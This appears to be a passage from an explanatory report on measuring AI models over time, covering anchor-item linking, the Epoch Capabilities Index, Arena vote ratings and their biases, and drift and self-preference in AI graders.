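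### Linking old and new versions of a test

Replacement questions also age. Scale AI promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, and its page *gsm1k* on the sharing site Hugging Face now lists the files. Its GSM1k leaderboard, *Math*, has been labelled "deprecated" since January 2025. A newer model may have been trained on both the old and the new questions. Leakage would then raise both scores, and the gap between them would understate it.

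Evaluators can keep replacing the questions, but then they need a way to compare scores from different versions of the test. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that tests for people have the same problem, since equal scores on different questions can represent different levels of ability. Examiners solve it with anchor items, which are questions that appear in both versions. Suppose one group of students averages 70% on last year's test and another averages 75% on this year's. If both groups get 60% of the shared questions right, they are probably equally able, and this year's other questions are probably easier than last year's.

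Item response theory, the statistical theory behind many modern exams, makes this precise. In its simplest form,

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty

Examiners keep the anchors' difficulties fixed, use them to estimate each person's ability, and then work out the difficulty of the new questions. The method fails if an anchor's difficulty changes, for instance because the anchor has leaked. Anchors are more likely to leak than other questions because they stay in use for longer.

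Suppose two versions of a benchmark share ten anchor questions. An updated model improves by 0.5 in log-odds on nine of them and by 2.5 on the tenth, which has leaked. The average improvement is 0.7, which overstates the model's ability by 0.2, or about 5 percentage points of accuracy for a model that scores near 50%. This also makes the new questions look 0.2 harder than they are.

To prevent this, examiners look for anchors on which one group does better than its other answers predict. They remove these from the link, re-estimate everyone's ability and repeat the check. A removed question can stay in the test with a new difficulty estimate. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) describes three rounds of a similar procedure to find AI benchmark questions that favour particular families of models. The researchers chose the questions using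 models from half of the companies and scored models from the other half, so no company's models influenced the choice of questions used to score them.

This procedure works only if most of the anchors are sound. If eight of the ten have leaked, the two sound ones will look like outliers and the examiner will remove them. Agreement between anchors doesn't show that they are sound, because they may share the same fault, as Fukushima's two water-level gauges did.

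Several recent projects use anchors to keep AI benchmarks up to date. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a system that generates new questions near the limit of a model's ability and places them on a scale set by stored anchors. For each anchor, at least one model in a reference panel must succeed between 20% and 80% of the time, which excludes questions that are too easy or too hard for the whole panel. *Growing Pains*, by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, adds benchmarks to a scale one at a time while keeping the earlier questions' difficulties fixed. This preserves old scores but assumes the old questions haven't aged. For human exams, *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) proposes estimating difficulties separately for each period and combining the results, so an update requires analysing only the new data.

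Versions of a test can be linked through models that have taken all of them, instead of through shared questions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links groups of questions this way. A frozen model can take every version because, unlike a student, it doesn't get tired or improve with practice. It makes a useful link as long as none of the versions were in its training data and its scores aren't close to the minimum or maximum.

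### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses shared models to link whole benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

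The index depends heavily on overlap, meaning models tested on several of the same benchmarks. Suppose one group of models was tested only on old benchmarks and another only on new ones. Adding ten points to the capability of every model in the second group, and to the difficulty of every new benchmark, would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so the results couldn't show which group was better. Testing some models on both old and new benchmarks solves this problem.

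In practice, the overlap is far from complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted an early version of the index to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Scores near 0% or 100% contribute little to the link, so Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had done well.

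The index gives each benchmark a single difficulty for all dates, so it can't account for a benchmark becoming easier as it ages. If the questions leak, higher scores look like greater capability. If the index used only the leaked benchmark, a leak that raised a model's score from 50% to 60% would add about 2 index points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. It would add about 5 on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning skills, because its slope is lower. Averaging over other benchmarks reduces the error unless they have leaked too. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that the index can overestimate models whose developers optimise for particular benchmarks.

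Leakage could also distort the scale. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and measures every other model relative to these two. If leakage had inflated GPT-5's measured capability by the equivalent of 2 points, the index would understate every later model's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about a tenth.

Epoch recalculates the whole index when it adds data, so a model's value can shift even if its own results have not changed. To monitor a deployed model with this method, an evaluator should therefore enter its results from each date as if they came from separate models, then compare the two values from the same calculation. If the evaluator pools them under one name, the formula assumes that the model's capability never changed.

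## Comparing two answers under a changing judge: Arena votes and AI graders

Two models can be compared by having both answer the same new question and having someone pick the better answer, which requires no fixed questions or answer key. Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena, ranks models this way from its visitors' votes. Researchers and companies often use another AI model as the judge. People's standards change over time, and AI graders change when their developers update them. Comparing two answers cancels out such a change only if it affects the judge's ratings of both answers equally.

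### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, and two models answer it side by side under the labels Model A and Model B. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names. The same person judges both answers at once, whereas an A/B test shows each user only one version.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

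P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. The 400 comes from the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

Suppose model A beats model B in 64 of 100 votes, and B beats model C by the same margin. The odds in each pairing are 64 to 36, or 1.78 to 1, which gives a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(1.78), or about 100 points. If B is rated 1,200, A is rated 1,300 and C is rated 1,100. No vote has compared A with C, but the formula predicts that A would win 76% of the time. With hundreds of models, the results are never this consistent, so the software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes.

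Adding 500 to all three ratings changes no prediction, because (R_A + 500) − (R_B + 500) is still R_A − R_B. The votes therefore don't determine a zero point, so someone has to choose one. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) sets a 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1,000 and rates other models relative to it. If every model became 50 points worse overnight, the ratings would not change.

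### Strictness, prompts and tastes

Suppose a voter's impression of an answer is the model's rating plus two other terms. One is m, the voter's mood or strictness, which applies to both answers. The other is t, any liking for that model's style. Then

impression of A − impression of B = (R_A + m + t_A) − (R_B + m + t_B) = (R_A − R_B) + (t_A − t_B)

The mood cancels and the taste does not.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested the first half of this on 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only pairs of frozen models, such as dated snapshots and models with published weights. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024 it rose by about 14 points in seven months. Over those months, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed level, with a 95% interval for the change of −1.9 to +1.9 points. Votes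 from the same internet address also became harsher, so an influx of new voters can't be the whole explanation.

The evidence is weaker for 2023, when fewer people voted. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points that year and only partly recovered. The records also omit the text of the prompts, which may have become harder in ways the statistical controls missed.

Anyone tracking "both are bad" votes model by model would have concluded that 17 of 18 frozen models had got worse. For each model, Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that drift. This reduced the average increase from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, a rejection ratio of about 7 to 1. That ratio is far below a pressure cell's but much better than the 1.5 to 1 for the CORE-Bench harness change.

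Stricter voters can still shrink the gap between two models' ratings, because Chen, Zheng and Zhu count "both are bad" as half a win for each side, like a tie. Suppose 64% of votes pick a winner and the stronger model gets two thirds of them. Its score is 0.64 × 2/3 + 0.36 × 1/2, or 61%, which corresponds to a lead of 75 points. If stricter voters pick a winner only half the time, still by two to one, the score drops to 58% and the lead to 58 points, although neither model has changed.

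A change in the mix of prompts does not cancel out of the comparison if it favors one model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Russian prompts grew from 1% of Arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If a model beats its rival on 60% of other prompts but only 40% of Russian ones, that growth alone would cut its rating lead from 69 points to 48.

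Tastes in style have the same effect. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Arena, added terms for answer length, headings, bold type and lists to the formula. These terms correct only for the features they measure. An update that makes a model wordier might therefore raise its ordinary rating but leave its style-controlled rating unchanged.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two more biases, which appeared after the site began turning a tenth of its one-model chats into comparisons. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Random placement would even out the left-side bias over many votes, but not the company bias. Arena now estimates both and removes them from the ratings. The converted chats also contain longer and harder prompts, so including them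 from May 2026 could change ratings even if the models stayed the same.

### Following one model

A rating that pools all of a model's votes reacts slowly to an update. Suppose a model collects 10,000 votes while its true level is 1,300, then 2,000 more after an unannounced change lowers it to 1,250. The pooled rating is about 1,292. Treating the two periods as separate models avoids this, as with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Against frozen opponents that matched the model's original strength, a 50-point drop lowers its win rate from 50% to 43%, and detecting that reliably takes about 760 decisive votes in each period. Arena did something similar in July 2026, when it restarted Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

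Arena sometimes briefly serves one model from two API addresses, so some battles compare the model with itself. These votes contain no information about the ranking, and Arena has filtered them out since October 2025. But they could serve as a zero check, because if the answers from one address won much more than half the time, that would point to a fault at the other.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

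Even with fair voters, a comparison can be unfair if models are entered on different terms. Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected 5,800 live battles in early 2025 to identify unreleased models running under code names. Most of the team worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on Arena.

Arena let companies test such models privately and publish only the one they chose. Meta had 27 private variants on the site before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Every rating contains some random error, so the highest of many ratings is usually too high. If 27 equally good variants each have a standard error of 11 points, the highest rating will overstate that variant's true level by about 22 points on average. A rival that enters a single model gets no such boost, so subtracting one company's rating from the other's doesn't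 remove it.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which was in effect a zero check. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not surprising, but a company allowed to keep the higher score would still have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

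Exposure was also unequal. Some OpenAI and Google models appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, exceeded 3.3%. Ten times as many votes cut a rating's standard error to about a third but don't favour either side. Access to prompts is a bigger advantage, because companies that serve their own models receive every prompt those models answer, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data instead of none, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly.

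When Arena removes a model, the model's rating becomes a stored baseline based on old prompts. By April 2025, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. Removing models also leaves evaluators with fewer frozen models to use as reference arms. If too many disappear, old and new models may not overlap enough to be compared. The Epoch Capabilities Index also depends on this kind of overlap.

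### Arena's reply and later changes

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of these points. It says that private testing is open to every provider under a policy published in March 2024, and that Arena shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It dismisses the ArenaHard result because an AI model, not people, graded the answers.

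The main dispute is over how much private testing raises a model's score. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but report inconsistent results: about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary, and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If the gain comes only from luck, LMArena's estimate is more plausible because it reflects the noise in ratings based on that many votes.

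Companies also learn from private testing which style voters like, and the resulting gain does not fade with more votes. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on the site was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The rating therefore applied to a different model from the one Meta had released, and Arena added the released version separately.

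Arena has since changed some of its rules. The last column below follows Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy as of October 2026, and the changelog:

| Practice | How it treats the arms unequally | Arena's rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing | One company keeps the best of many scores, another has only one | Companies may still test several variants, but a released model's score is "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes |
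| Unequal sampling | Some models get more votes and more prompts | Sampling is typically uniform, with adjustments, and the formula gives less weight to over-represented battles |
| Removal | Some ratings rest on old prompts | Removal continues, with a public list of retired models |

Fresh votes reduce the bonus from a lucky score but may not remove it. If Arena pools 3,000 votes from before a release with 2,000 from afterwards, 60% of the original bonus remains, or about 7 of LMArena's 11 points. Using only the fresh votes would remove it. Reweighting, which Arena introduced in July 2025, stops frequently shown models from dominating the calculation, but it doesn't make up for the prompts that other models never received. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private result and cap the number of variants, and the policy does neither.

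### When the grader changes

One score on Arena's leaderboard for AI agents depends on how often their commands fail. In October 2026 Arena replaced the simple rules that identified these failures, sometimes wrongly, with an AI judge. It changed the scoring formula at the same time, and many models' scores shifted. The old scores were no longer comparable with the new ones, so Arena announced that it would publish past scores recalculated under the new method.

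Any evaluator who compares a stored score with one from an updated grader has the same problem:

new score − stored score = (q_new − q_old) + (g_new − g_old)

Here q is the quality of the answers and g is the grader's leniency. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured the second bracket by having old and new versions of several models grade the same machine-learning research proposals:

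| Grader update | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Change in the top 30% of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.33 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.11 (possibly chance) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.45 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | −0.73 | – |

Newer graders were not consistently stricter. Some of the turnover in the last column is noise, because running the same version twice also changes the list. The updates themselves added 12 percentage points to the turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

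Adding a constant to the old scores can't correct most of this. The new Gemma scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than its predecessor did and strong ones 0.43 higher, so its average barely moved while the gap between weak and strong widened by 1.23. Mistral's update was worse, because 93% of proposals now got the same score. The new version still wrote specific comments on each proposal and could list its defects, but its scores no longer reflected them.

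### Regrading saved answers

Evaluators can solve this by saving the answers as well as the scores. After a grader update, the evaluator pairs each saved answer with the deployed model's new answer to the same prompt, removes names and dates, and has one grader judge both. Suppose the January answers averaged 7.8 out of 10 under the old grader, and the June answers average 7.2 under the new one. If the new grader scores the January answers too, averaging 7.1, the apparent fall of 0.6 becomes a gain of 0.1.

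This cancels the grader's overall strictness, but the result still depends on the choice of grader. If an update to the deployed model turned weak answers into strong ones, the measured improvement would be larger with the new Gemma as grader than with the old one. A grader like the new Mistral would give both answers in most pairs the same score and hide a real change, as two blocked impulse lines do.

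Only the grading is concurrent. The January answers also came from January's harness and servers, so the measured difference still includes any changes to those. A January answer about current events may lose only because it is out of date.

Evaluators also have to notice when a grader changes. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to do this with a fixed set of answers that people have already scored, like the anchor items in an exam. The current AI grader rescores one of these answers at regular intervals. The answers and the human scores never change, so a shift in the gap between human and AI scores must come from the grader. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the system correctly identified the grader as the source of the change in all 60 runs. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised false alarms on 75% of streams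 in which nothing had changed.

Li's method attributes the problem to the grader whenever the alarms for the grader and the product go off close together, so it can overlook a real decline in the product that coincides with a grader update. Fixed answers also can't reveal a problem that *PromptOps* (2026) describes, in which an unchanged grader agrees less with people because users have begun asking for different things.

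### Order

AI graders often favour an answer because of its position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 graders and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), reversing the order of the answers changed 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's verdicts. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs. It chose whichever answer came second on 794 of them and whichever came first on one.

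Judging each pair in both orders balances this bias. If a grader picks the second of two equally good answers 70% of the time, each answer wins 30% of the time when shown first and 70% when shown second, which averages 50%. Asking again in the same order leaves the bias in place and adds little accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that taking the majority of five votes from one small Qwen grader raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the grader kept making the same mistakes.

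A very strong order bias also hides real differences. Suppose a grader would prefer the better answer 70% of the time without any bias, but position shifts the log-odds by 3 toward the second answer. The better answer then wins 10% of the time when shown first and 98% when shown second. The average is 54%, so most of the preference is lost. Averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages would recover the 70%, but the evaluator would need many more comparisons because both win rates are so close to 0% or 100%.

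### A grader's own style

Reversing the order of the answers doesn't correct a grader's preference for its own writing. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had AI models rank answers to medical questions, and every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the other graders did. Hiding which model wrote each answer gives little protection, since the bias fell by about 8% when the researchers revealed the names.

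Self-preference varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT graders and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than quality explained. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. GPT and Claude graders also favoured other models from the same company. Some apparent self-preference may just be poor judgement on hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore checks whether a grader chooses its own wrong answer more often than an equally wrong one from a model of similar ability.

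In monitoring, a Claude grader might favour a Claude model's saved and new answers equally, and the bias would cancel out. But if the evaluator upgrades the grader to the same version as the deployed model, only the new answers come from the grader's own version. The grader might then favour them, and an update that improved nothing could win the comparison.

Using graders from two companies makes it possible to estimate the bias. Here is an invented example:

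| | Company 1's model | Company 2's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1's grader | 8.0 | 7.4 | 0.6 |
| Company 2's grader | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 |

Subtracting the second difference from the first removes the quality of the answers and the second grader's greater strictness. The remaining 0.6 is the two graders' combined bias towards their own companies' models. If they are equally biased, each adds 0.3, and company 1's model is really 0.3 better. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, applied the same reasoning to 7,489 verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and found that graders were modestly lenient towards answers from their own model family. The calculation doesn't show which grader is more biased, so an evaluator who needs a single verdict would do better to use a grader from a third company.
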